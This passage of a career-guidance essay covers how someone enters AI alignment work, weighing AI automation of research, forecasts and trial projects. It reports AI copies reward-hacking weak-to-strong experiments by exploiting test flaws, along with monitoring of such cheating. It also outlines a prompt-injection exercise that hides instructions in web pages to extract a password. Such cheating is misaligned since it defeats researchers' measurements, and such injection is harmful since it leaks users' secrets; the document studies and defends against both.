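The committee then decides to require better tests by law. Luis knows which agency has the authority and staff to enforce this, which members will object and what they might accept instead. Dana could write a more precise definition of a good test, but she might assign enforcement to an agency that has no power to demand access to the model. She could learn what the agencies do from BlueDot Impact's governance course, which takes six days full time, but she still wouldn't know the people or how they behave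 when a deadline is close.

They would also qualify for different jobs. Dana might meet the requirements for CAISI's agent security team if one of her two years was at a high enough level. A full Horizon fellowship typically requires three years of relevant work or a doctorate, so she would probably enter as a junior fellow, and Horizon places junior fellows only in think tanks, for six months. Applications for the 2027 fellowship closed in August 2026 and placements begin the following summer, so on a similar timetable she would have to apply nearly a year before she wanted to change jobs. Luis could look for a more senior post in Congress. If his committee work dealt with AI or security, he would also just reach the usual range of two to six or more years of experience for Horizon's rapid response programme.

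The larger difference is how easily each could catch up. By Mukobi's estimates, Luis could get from his evening course to original experiments in another 600 to 1,300 hours, or 14 to 30 months at ten hours a week, without leaving his job. Dana can't work for a committee in the evenings. She could join Horizon's online Career Accelerator, which runs from September to May and has no minimum requirements, according to the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). That would help her decide whether policy suits her, but it wouldn't give her experience of working in government.

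Luis's order is better for most policy jobs. Dana's is better for jobs that involve building tests or checking companies' technical claims, because Luis won't gain two years' worth of professional engineering experience in his evenings either. Dana also has more to fall back on if she dislikes policy, since engineering usually pays better and is more secure.

Some people may be able to do both at once. Euronews (2025) reported that the US Tech Force planned to bring about 1,000 mostly early-career technologists into the federal government for one to two years. It mainly aims to modernise the government's technology, so participants may learn more about how agencies buy and approve software than about how they write rules. A technical job at CAISI would be closer to what Dana and Luis want, because its agent security researchers test AI systems and advise other agencies on using them safely.

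## Is engineering skill still worth building when AI writes most of the code?

The choice between Dana's route and Luis's depends partly on what two years of engineering experience will be worth, and that is changing quickly. At Anthropic, for example, an AI model now writes most of the code.

### How much of the work does AI do?

Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote 80% of the company's code (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). In September the share was over 90%, according to the company's securities filing (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, October 2026). Engineers there increasingly tell Claude what to build and then check the result.

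Research involves much more than code, so Anthropic also estimates how much of its research and development Claude leads. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* puts that share at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

More code doesn't bring a matching increase in research. The Next Web describes how human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing so much. If coding takes up a share p of a project, and AI makes coding s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

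1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding is half the work and becomes ten times faster, the project goes about 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would only double its speed. In a discussion Kwa started about Anthropic's figures, one person said they could now test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees to assess AI's effect on the company's progress. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

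The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

### Why quick feedback makes work easier to automate

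AI companies train models to code partly through reinforcement learning. Suppose a model writes 16 versions of a program, and four pass a set of automatic tests. Each version scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, so the average is 0.25. One common method subtracts this average from each score, which gives +0.75 for the versions that passed and −0.25 for those that failed. Training then makes the model more likely to write the versions with positive results and less likely to write those with negative results, and larger differences from the average have a larger effect. Nobody has to read the programs, and the company can repeat this as often as its computers allow.

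80,000 Hours' *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?* argues that models improved so quickly at mathematics and coding because a computer can check the answers at once. AI developers can't train a model the same way to write alignment proposals that will still work in five years. They would have to wait five years for each score, or ask people to rate proposals now, which would train the model to write proposals that people like. The article predicts that people will stay useful for longer in work such as directing a research project, where success is hard to define and takes years to show.

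People, like AI, learn debugging quickly because it gives fast feedback. Nanda's timetable starts with the skills that give the fastest feedback, so a beginner who follows it learns skills in roughly the order AI takes them over. The match isn't exact, because AI also needs data to learn from. A plumber finds out at once whether a pipe leaks, but 80,000 Hours thinks plumbing is a long way from automation because the internet contains so little data about physical movement.

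### Africa's four categories

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (March 2026), alignment researcher David Africa applies this reasoning to the whole field. Africa argues that five properties determine how quickly AI will take over a task: how easily people can check the output, how well they can specify the task, how fast feedback comes, how much training data exists, and how many fields the task combines. These properties tend to vary together, so Africa sorts alignment work into four categories.

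| Category | Example | Forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A. Carrying out a specified task | Training a sparse autoencoder with given settings | AI does nearly all of it within 6 to 12 months |
| B. Open-ended technical work in one field | Designing a new test for flattery | Further progress, perhaps slower in theory than in machine learning |
| C. Making a vague concern precise | Defining deception well enough to test for it | Perhaps twice the output, but no larger change within 18 months |
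| D. Judging what is worth doing | Setting a research agenda | Probably the last to go |

One project can involve all four. Suppose researchers worry that models behave better when they suspect a test. Someone first decides that the worry deserves six months of work (D). Someone then has to define "suspect", since a model might mention the test in its reasoning, show signs of suspicion in its internal numbers, or act differently (C). A researcher designs pairs of scenarios that differ only in how realistic they look (B), and an engineer runs a thousand pairs and counts the differences (A).

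Africa thinks most alignment agendas are stuck at category C. Three of the five he considered had not yet found the right precise questions. He therefore advised his team to stop hiring or funding people mainly for category A and look for people with research taste.

The forecast for category A looks about right so far. Its window runs from September 2026 to March 2027, and by September 2026 Claude was writing over 90% of Anthropic's code. But Anthropic is only one company, it can use stronger models than it sells, and running an experiment takes more than writing code.

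Some of Africa's dates were too cautious even on his own figures. He used METR's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model can complete about half the time. He started from 14.5 hours, though he suspected this was too high, and in his middle case it doubled every 129 days. Mid-October was about 214 days away, which gives

14.5 × 2^(214/129) ≈ 46 hours

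Africa calls this about two days, but he must be counting 24 hours in a day. At eight hours a day, it would take a person nearly six days. In his middle case, models therefore manage a week's work in autumn 2026, although he wrote that this would become feasible by mid-2027. It is hard to say which of his cases came closest. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

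The forecasts for C and D are harder to check. Africa called the quantitative evidence on C thin and asked readers to suggest benchmarks. The lack of a good test is one reason to expect slow progress there, but it also means people might not notice if progress sped up.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

A month later, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI chose its own ideas as well as carrying them out. The problem was how a weak model can train a stronger one, which stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The weak model labels some examples, the strong model learns from those labels, and researchers calculate how much of the gap between them it has closed:

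recovered = (strong model's score − weak model's score) / (best possible score − weak model's score)

If the weak model gets 60% of the answers right and the strong one could reach 80% with perfect labels, then a strong model that reaches 64.6% has recovered 0.23 of the gap.

That was the best result two researchers got in seven days of tuning four methods from earlier papers. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, sharing their findings and code. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the copies reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

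The methods did not always work outside the setting where they were found. The best one, found on a dataset of chat answers, scored 0.94 in mathematics but only 0.47 in coding, though its coding score was still twice that of the human researchers' method. The second-best worked in mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its full training system, the model improved by half a point, which could have been chance.

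According to Anthropic's summary, this trial used the most effective method, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, identify it as one that had scored 0.78. That method estimated which of the weak model's labels were wrong, partly from the strong model's preferences, which were too faint on the production data to help. The method that scored 0.97 may therefore never have had a full-scale trial.

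People contributed more than the scores reflect. They picked a problem with one clear measure of success and gave each copy of Claude a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without those starting points, the copies soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still did almost three times as well as the human researchers.

The copies also cheated. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the weak model. Copies also worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had tried hard to design tests that were difficult to cheat on, but they predicted none of these methods. They disqualified the results in which they found cheating.

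*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), a larger study from August, reported a better result at full scale. Claude trained models to avoid ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. The models improved on all ten, and the methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. In 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

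Claude's lead over human researchers in this study is less impressive than it looks. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, while the proposals of six experienced researchers closed 20%. But the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their methods after seeing the results. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one. Claude also mostly refined known ideas. On flattery, 98% of its proposals used one published technique.

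These experiments leave less work for people whose main skill is improving a score someone else chose. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck in alignment research is moving to designing tests that AI can work towards without exploiting their flaws. Anthropic adds that some failures may be too rare or too recent for any benchmark to cover, and that it didn't check whether the August improvements would survive extensive further training.

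### What engineers can still do

AI-written experiments can go wrong in ways that produce no error message. Suppose an agent trains a linear probe to recognise true statements. The data contains 1,000 statements, each in four different wordings, and the agent trains on a random 80% of the 4,000 sentences and tests on the rest. For any test sentence, the chance that none of the other three wordings is in the training data is about

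0.2³ = 0.8%

Nearly every test sentence therefore closely resembles one in the training data, so a probe that has only memorised the statements will get an excellent score. Someone at the working level could find the mistake by reading the line of code that splits the data, but someone who has never run such an experiment probably wouldn't know to look there.

Another model might find this mistake too. In the August study, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 records of the agents' work, and it found attempts to cheat in 39 of them. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that this caught most of the cheating, because current models still tend to reveal such attempts in their reasoning, but it warns that future models may not. For now, at least, someone on the team needs to be able to check the reviewing model's work.

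80,000 Hours also argues that the parts of machine learning engineering that only people can do are becoming more valuable as AI takes over the rest, and it cites rapidly rising salaries as evidence. It compares this to what happened to bank clerks. When cash machines spread, the number of clerks per American bank branch fell from 21 to 13, but branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and employed more clerks overall for about two decades. Online banking later reduced the number of clerks. 80,000 Hours also says that many promising safety ideas still need engineers to carry them out.

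Salaries mostly show what companies will pay engineers who are already good. 80,000 Hours sees signs that companies are hiring fewer of the most junior software engineers while employing more senior ones, and MATS's interviewees said that senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than juniors did. So experienced programmers have good reason to use their skill in alignment now, but it is much riskier for a beginner to spend five years building that skill.

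80,000 Hours' criteria give reasons both for and against that bet. The organization recommends skills that other people can't learn quickly, because those skills stay scarce, and deep engineering is one of them. It also warns that long training is becoming riskier as the job market changes faster, and gives eight years of medical school as an example.

The value of the remaining work could also disappear suddenly. 80,000 Hours describes an economic model by the research institute Epoch AI in which wages keep rising as long as people are needed for even 1% of tasks, but collapse soon after AI can do every task. High pay for the engineering work that people still do therefore wouldn't show whether wages will keep rising or collapse.

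### Learning to code with AI help

Beginners are learning to check code when many working programmers no longer want to write it without AI. METR (2026) surveyed the developers in a study of AI's effect on productivity, and 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested how AI assistance affects learning. They recruited 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library that helps a program handle several jobs at once. They randomly assigned each engineer to work with or without an AI assistant. Everyone completed short coding tasks with Trio, then took a quiz on it without AI.

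The engineers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who hadn't, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen engineer who worked without AI would outscore a randomly chosen AI user about 70% of the time. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could have been due to chance. The score gap was widest on questions about debugging, which is the skill people most need for checking AI-written code.

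Scores varied a lot with how the engineers used the assistant. Those who handed it the whole task, or relied on it to fix each error, typically scored below 40%. Those who asked it to explain the code, or asked only about concepts, scored 65% or more. But the engineers chose how to use it, so the ones who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

The study tested people on one library, with a quiz straight after the tasks, so it can't show how much they would know after a year. But its result is consistent with other research. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled experiments repeatedly find AI can improve people's immediate work while leaving their later unaided ability the same or worse, depending on how they use it. The paper doesn't claim that AI is eroding skills across whole workforces, because nobody yet measures learning on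 that scale.

A beginner could therefore write the first few experiments by hand and use AI mainly for explanations. After that, a useful exercise is to ask a model to plant one mistake in a working experiment, then look for it without help before asking for the answer. This takes under an hour and practises finding mistakes, a skill employers still need from people.

### Is breadth any safer?

Mathematics is not a refuge from automation. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean, so companies can train models on proofs much as they train them on code. Africa still expected well-defined mathematical work to lag 6 to 12 months behind machine learning experiments. In March 2026 the best model solved 37.5% of the problems in the hardest part of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. By September the best score was 97.6%, according to QbitAI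 (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported the result. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong user djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as solved within six months. Africa had put finding a new proof strategy in category B, so AI has already gone well beyond carrying out instructions.

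A proof checker doesn't stop people from proving the wrong theorem, as Kwa warned. Suppose researchers prove that an AI will never delete a file unless its owner agrees. Even if the proof is correct, the AI could lie to the owner about what is in the file. Somebody has to notice that the theorem leaves out deception and define deception well enough to include it. This takes mathematics, just as finding a flaw in an experiment takes some engineering, but being quick at proofs no longer gives people much of an advantage.

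Some security work is easy to score and some is not. A program can check whether an attack got into a test network, so models can practise large numbers of attacks. It is much harder to score a judgement about which attackers a company should worry about, or how much inconvenience its researchers will tolerate. In policy, 80,000 Hours expects AI to take over much of the routine analysis, but thinks citizens will want people to make the decisions for a while longer.

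Philosophy looks safest by this standard, because much of it is conceptual work in Carlsmith's sense, with no clear test. But the lack of a clear test also makes good judgement hard to learn and hard for an employer to recognise. A philosophy graduate who isn't good at judging arguments isn't protected from AI, which can already produce plausible arguments easily. Broad study helps people stay useful only if it improves their judgement, which is harder for them to check than whether their code works.

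### How long might people keep the advantage?

Africa expected that AI would not take over much research taste or alignment judgement within 18 months (by about September 2027). One person whose views he collected thought that by the end of 2026 people might have no better ideas than AI about what to pursue, but Africa considered this highly speculative. He also said his forecast could fail if, for example, a tool could quickly turn a definition into testable predictions, because category C work would then be much easier to check and so easier to automate.

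Wen and colleagues question whether AI needs taste at all. If a model can easily try hundreds of ideas, it may find the one an expert would have picked, along with some the expert would have rejected. This worked in their experiment because every idea got a score within hours, so it helps much less with ideas that nobody can test yet.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in its assessment of Anthropic, thinks change could come very quickly. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the argument starts from METR's estimate that progress has doubled. Better algorithms account for only part of that progress, so Cotra reasons that they must be improving about two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays on its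 old path, then

rate of improvement ∝ √(research work)

and researchers must be getting through 2² to 3², or four to nine, times as much work. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times, because the easier discoveries run out sooner when people make them faster. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times. If this continues to compound, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

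The answer depends heavily on how much labour matters compared with computing power. If labour counts for twice as much, the same calculation gives 2^1.5 to 3^1.5, or roughly three to five times as much work before Cotra's final adjustment. Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain.

Other forecasters also expect rapid change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. It also notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If METR's estimate is right, Greenblatt, a well-informed forecaster, was much too cautious.

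The best reason to doubt the shortest forecasts is that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica points out. We can infer little from it about how quickly AI is getting better at choosing research questions or deciding whether a system is safe, the work Africa expected people to keep doing longest.

Someone who started Mukobi's curriculum of 700 to 1,400 hours in early December 2026 and studied 40 hours a week would finish between April and August 2027, before Africa's 18 months are up. At ten hours a week, they would finish between spring 2028 and summer 2029, after the date by which Todd thinks AI could be doing nearly all of Anthropic's research. Someone who spent five years in industry instead would finish in late 2031. None of these forecasts is reliable enough to plan a career around, but they make the slower routes riskier, especially for people who would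 learn little besides coding on the way.

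## How long should an entrant try different work before committing?

A newcomer who trains for the wrong kind of work can lose months or years. Economists use the term match quality for how well a person's abilities and interests fit their work. People discover their match quality mainly by doing the work, so trying several fields first improves the odds of choosing well. But it also leaves less time to get good at one of them.

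### Early and late specialisation in Britain

The economist Ofer Malamud studied this trade-off by comparing English and Scottish universities. While still at school, English students applied to study one subject, and most universities made students who switched start again. Scottish universities admitted students to a broad faculty and had them take several subjects for two years before choosing one. Students in both countries graduated at about the same age, but the Scots made their final choice roughly two years later.

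*Discovering One's Talent* (Malamud, 2009) begins with a model in which each course teaches a student some skill and gives a rough idea of how well the field suits them. In the simulations, students take 21 courses and choose between two fields. Early specialists take two courses in each field before they choose, and late specialists take six. Both take their remaining courses in the chosen field, so early specialists finish with 19 courses in it and late specialists with 15. With the noise Malamud assumes, early specialists choose the field that suits them better about 70% of the time, and late specialists about 78%.

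Some graduates then realise they chose the wrong field. An early specialist who switches goes from 19 courses' worth of relevant skill to two, while a late specialist goes from 15 to six. If university mattered mainly for the skills it taught, we would expect the English, who specialised early, to switch less often because they had more to lose. If finding the right field mattered enough, we would expect them to switch more often because more of them had chosen the wrong one.

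Malamud looked at nearly 14,000 people who graduated in 1980 and had a job within a year, and sorted their subjects and occupations into 12 broad groups. Graduates of English universities switched fields more often, with 49% working outside their field compared with 42% of graduates of Scottish universities. The gap was about six percentage points after Malamud adjusted for what people had studied. Undecided students may have chosen Scotland because it let them choose a field later, which would hide part of the effect. When Malamud used students' home regions to correct for this, the gap grew to between 9 and 11 points.

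Two checks support the explanation. Malamud found no difference between Welsh and English students, who specialised equally early. He also found none between people with postgraduate degrees from England and Scotland, where those degrees were equally specialised. At university, when changing was easier, 18% of the Scots changed subject, compared with 7% of the English, so the Scots were not simply less inclined to change their minds.

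Waiting two years to specialise seems to have made little difference to the average graduate's pay. Malamud (2010), in *Breadth vs. Depth*, used a survey of 1980 graduates and found that people who left their field earned about 7% less in their first year, but had caught up after six years. Average earnings in England and Scotland didn't differ significantly at either point. Malamud suggests that the benefits of waiting may have come in forms other than pay, or that the English made up for bad choices by switching. The survey included few Scots (213 in Malamud's earlier analysis of it), so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

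Part of the gap in switching may exist because Scottish employers preferred people with related degrees. The gap shrank when Malamud controlled for where people worked, and in the smaller survey it was no longer statistically significant. The students also had two years of organised teaching and exams to find out what suited them. A newcomer to alignment who tries fields alone for a few months may learn less.

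*Labor Market Returns to College Major Specificity* (Leighton and Speer, 2017) found that in the United States, the degrees whose skills transferred least between occupations paid best over time. Graduates with these degrees earned 8% more a year at the start. This is a good reason to stop exploring at some point, although it is evidence about what to study rather than when to choose it, and someone who tries four fields can still end up in a specialised one.

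### Is six months of trials worth it?

A simple model shows what the answer depends on. All the numbers in it are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

Suppose training for any kind of alignment work takes 12 months. After that, a well-matched person produces 1 unit of useful work a month and a badly matched person produces 0.5. Someone who commits at once has a 50% chance of a good match, so they produce 0.75 units a month on average. Someone who first spends six months trying several fields has an 80% chance, which gives 0.9 units a month, but they start six months later. Over H months in total, they produce

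- committing at once: 0.75(H − 12)
- six months of trials first: 0.9(H − 18)

These are equal when H is 48, so the trials are worthwhile only if the person has more than four years. If half the trial period counts as training, because the person learns things they will need anyway, they start work after 15 months instead of 18, and the break-even point falls to 30 months.

| Months available (H) | Commit at once | Trials first | Trials first, half counting as training |
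|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 9.0 | 5.4 | 8.1 |
| 36 | 18.0 | 16.2 | 18.9 |
| 48 | 27.0 | 27.0 | 29.7 |
| 60 | 36.0 | 37.8 | 40.5 |
| 120 | 81.0 | 91.8 | 94.5 |

Shorter trials can be more worthwhile, because you usually learn more about a field in the first few weeks of trying it than in the last few. Suppose a single month of trials gives half the improvement, raising the chance of a good match to 65%. Average output is then 0.825 units a month, and the entrant makes up the output lost during the trials after 23 months, even if the trials provide no training.

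The model also assumes that nobody changes field later, which makes the first choice look more important than it is. Suppose people find out at the end of their training whether they are well matched, and those who aren't can train for another 12 months in a new field, with a 50% chance of a good match. Over ten years, the advantage of trying fields first then falls from 10.8 units to 5.1. This may partly explain why Malamud found no difference in average pay.

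Many people can already do something useful, and over a short period this matters more than finding the perfect field. Suppose an experienced programmer could start building tools for a safety team after one month, but would be badly matched to the job. In 18 months they would produce 0.5 × 17 = 8.5 units. If they instead trained for something new, without trying different work first, they would produce only 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. Retraining would produce more only if they had more than 34 months.

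### How AI timelines change the answer

For someone entering alignment, H depends on how long people's work will still make a difference. In a May interview with Qureshi (2026), Benjamin Todd described three possible futures. In the first, AI companies build an automated AI researcher within a couple of years, and AGI follows by about 2030. In the second, bottlenecks such as slower growth in computing power delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s. In the third, current methods stop yielding gains and progress stalls, possibly for decades.

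Todd said that some of the forecasters he trusted most saw about a 10% chance of automated AI research starting in 2026. He also cited Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who gave it a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2028. The evidence since May has mostly pointed towards the shorter timelines, including METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed.

In the model, six months of trials don't produce a net benefit by the end of 2028, about 25 months away, but they do by the end of 2032, about 73 months away. Todd's first two futures therefore lead to opposite advice, and nobody knows which one to plan for.

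Someone unsure how long they have can average over the possibilities. Suppose they think there is a 60% chance of 24 months, a 30% chance of 72 months and a 10% chance of 240 months. They would expect to produce 36 units by committing at once and 37.8 by trying fields first. Although two years is the most likely outcome, the small chance of a long career is enough to favour the trials. But work may count for more if AGI comes soon, since fewer people will have prepared for it. If a unit of work in the 24-month future is worth twice as much as in the others, committing at once is slightly better, at 41.4 to 41.0.

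In the full interview published by 80,000 Hours, Todd reasons similarly. He suggests that most people plan for AGI arriving somewhat later than the shortest timelines. He says younger people should lean towards medium timelines, while established people, who have less to gain from further preparation, can concentrate on short ones. Some people argue that everyone should act as if AGI is very close, because those futures are the most dangerous and the least prepared for. Todd replies that a student who has just started university can do little by 2029, while someone who has spent ten years working their way up in government might be 10 or 100 times as useful as a new graduate.

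Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, reaches a similar conclusion. According to the note, it is plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start direct work immediately should focus on scenarios where AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027. Longer timelines leave more time to train researchers and understand the problem better. The note also estimates that, if people avoid an AI takeover, the future is worth 30–50% more in a 2035 scenario than in a 2027 one. By this reasoning, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should focus on 2027 only if they could cut it by more than about 1.5 points there.

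A strong programmer or an experienced security engineer should therefore probably apply for alignment work now and treat the job itself as the trial. BlueDot Impact's *Should you do an AI safety research / engineering project?* also advises people with strong technical skills or a strong portfolio to apply first and do a project later. A first-year student can spend several months on trials, especially during a degree they would do anyway. For a recent graduate who has to train from scratch, one month of trials looks better than six, because it is worthwhile even if they have only about two years.

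### Four cheap trials

The following trials take about a month in total. Most people can skip at least one, for example because they already know they dislike programming or have already worked in government. It helps to write down in advance what result would change your mind, since people easily find reasons to continue with whatever they tried first.

In a one-week experiment, you could test whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. You would ask it 200 questions with known answers, first plainly and then with a wrong answer that the user claims to believe. Suppose the model gets 160 right at first and changes 24 of those after the suggestion. Some answers might change even without the suggestion, so you should also ask the plain questions a second time. If ten of the 160 answers change on that repeat, the suggestion explains only about 14 of the 24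 changes.

Thinking of that check yourself, or wanting to know what those 14 questions had in common, is a good sign. Trouble installing software means very little. But if you do a second experiment with an AI assistant's help and still keep putting off reading the individual answers, work in which experiments play a smaller part would probably suit you better. 80,000 Hours thinks people who have never programmed may still suit this work if they break problems into logical parts, test their guesses, try many solutions and pay close attention to detail.

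An entrant could try writing an argument by choosing one claim, such as "a company can safely let a model check the training data for its successor", and spending a few days writing the best case for or against it in about 1,500 words. They could then send it to three people who know the subject and hold different views, ask each of them which step is weakest, and rewrite it. Someone with a mathematical background could instead define one of the claim's terms precisely and try to prove something small about it.

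Critics will disagree with almost any argument about alignment, so whether you can use their criticism is a better test than whether they disagree. If your revised argument answers the main objection, or you give up the claim and can explain why, that is a good reason to continue. If two critics independently point out the same confusion and you still can't see it after talking to them, conceptual work is probably a poor match for now. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work, was open in 2023 to hiring people with no research background. According to 80,000 Hours, it looked for original ideas about open problems, experience with algorithms, proofs or making concepts precise, broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, and a lot of prior thought about alignment.

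To try security work, an entrant can set up an AI agent in a closed environment on their own computer, give it a file containing a fake password, and ask it to summarise some web pages that the entrant has written. They spend a day hiding instructions in the pages to make the agent reveal the password, and the next day stopping those attacks without making the agent useless for ordinary pages. A friend then attacks it, because the entrant will have defended it only against the attacks they thought of.

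People who suit this work tend to still have ideas after their first ten attacks fail. If you ran out of ideas early and didn't much care how your friend got in, other work would probably suit you better. If you liked attacking but hated recording and fixing the weaknesses, you might still enjoy testing other people's systems, but you probably wouldn't enjoy defending one.

An entrant can try policy work by writing a two-page memo to a particular official about one decision, such as whether companies should have to report serious AI incidents within 72 hours. In the memo, they should explain who has the power to make that decision, who will object and what they recommend. They can then ask someone who has worked in government what that person would do after reading it. If the reader can't tell what the entrant is recommending, the entrant can rewrite the memo once and try again.

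Next, you could ask them to reject your main recommendation and give a realistic reason, then write half a page proposing something weaker that they might accept. If working out which part to save interests you, government work may suit you. If you would rather lose than propose the weaker version, you might do better in research or campaigning.

These trials fit into Todd's plan for entering the field in about three months. He recommends taking a short course to learn the main problems, then choosing a broad type of work and talking to as many people in it as possible. It helps to ask them what you should do over the next three months to have the best chance of getting a particular job. The next step is to apply widely and use any spare time for a project you can show to employers. The applications also serve as a trial, since Todd advises people who get no offers to spend one or two years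 learning a useful skill, in any field that teaches it well.

### How much should you trust the result?

A trial tells you less when feedback is slow, because you get fewer results from it. In Malamud's model, a student's estimate of how well a field suits them is an average of what they believed beforehand and what their courses suggest. The weight they should give to the courses is

n / (n + r)

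where n is the number of results and r measures how noisy each result is, compared with how much people differ in how well the field suits them. In the simulations r is 4.

If a week of coding gives you 20 clear results and an essay gets comments from two critics, then with r = 4 the coding trial gets a weight of 20/24, or 83%, and the essay gets 2/6, or 33%. A critic's comment is probably also noisier than a failed program, which would reduce the essay's weight further. You should therefore change your mind much more after a discouraging week of coding than after two discouraging comments on an essay, which should leave most of your earlier view in place.

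This makes it risky to choose whichever field you improve in fastest. Coding will often seem to be that field simply because you can see the improvement. The 20 results also don't measure your research taste well, and Nanda's small projects barely test it either.

Conceptual and policy trials therefore need more time or better judges. Writing three more essays would give you more evidence, and so would an hour with an experienced researcher who can explain why an argument fails. You can also compare your progress with that of people at the same stage, rather than with how quickly you learned to code. If you expect to have only two years, though, you may not have time for a trial that tells you much about conceptual work, so it makes sense to rely more on your record, such as whether you did well in a mathematics or philosophy degree.

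Early interest is another weak signal. Todd gives the example of Jess Whittlestone, who studied philosophy at Oxford and was most interested in continuing with it, but couldn't see how to have a large impact that way. She explored several other paths, worked on evidence-based policy at the Behavioural Insights Team, moved into AI policy and later led that work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Todd says she now finds AI policy very interesting. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, but a week of boredom with a new subject is a poor reason to drop it if the people judging your work think it is good.
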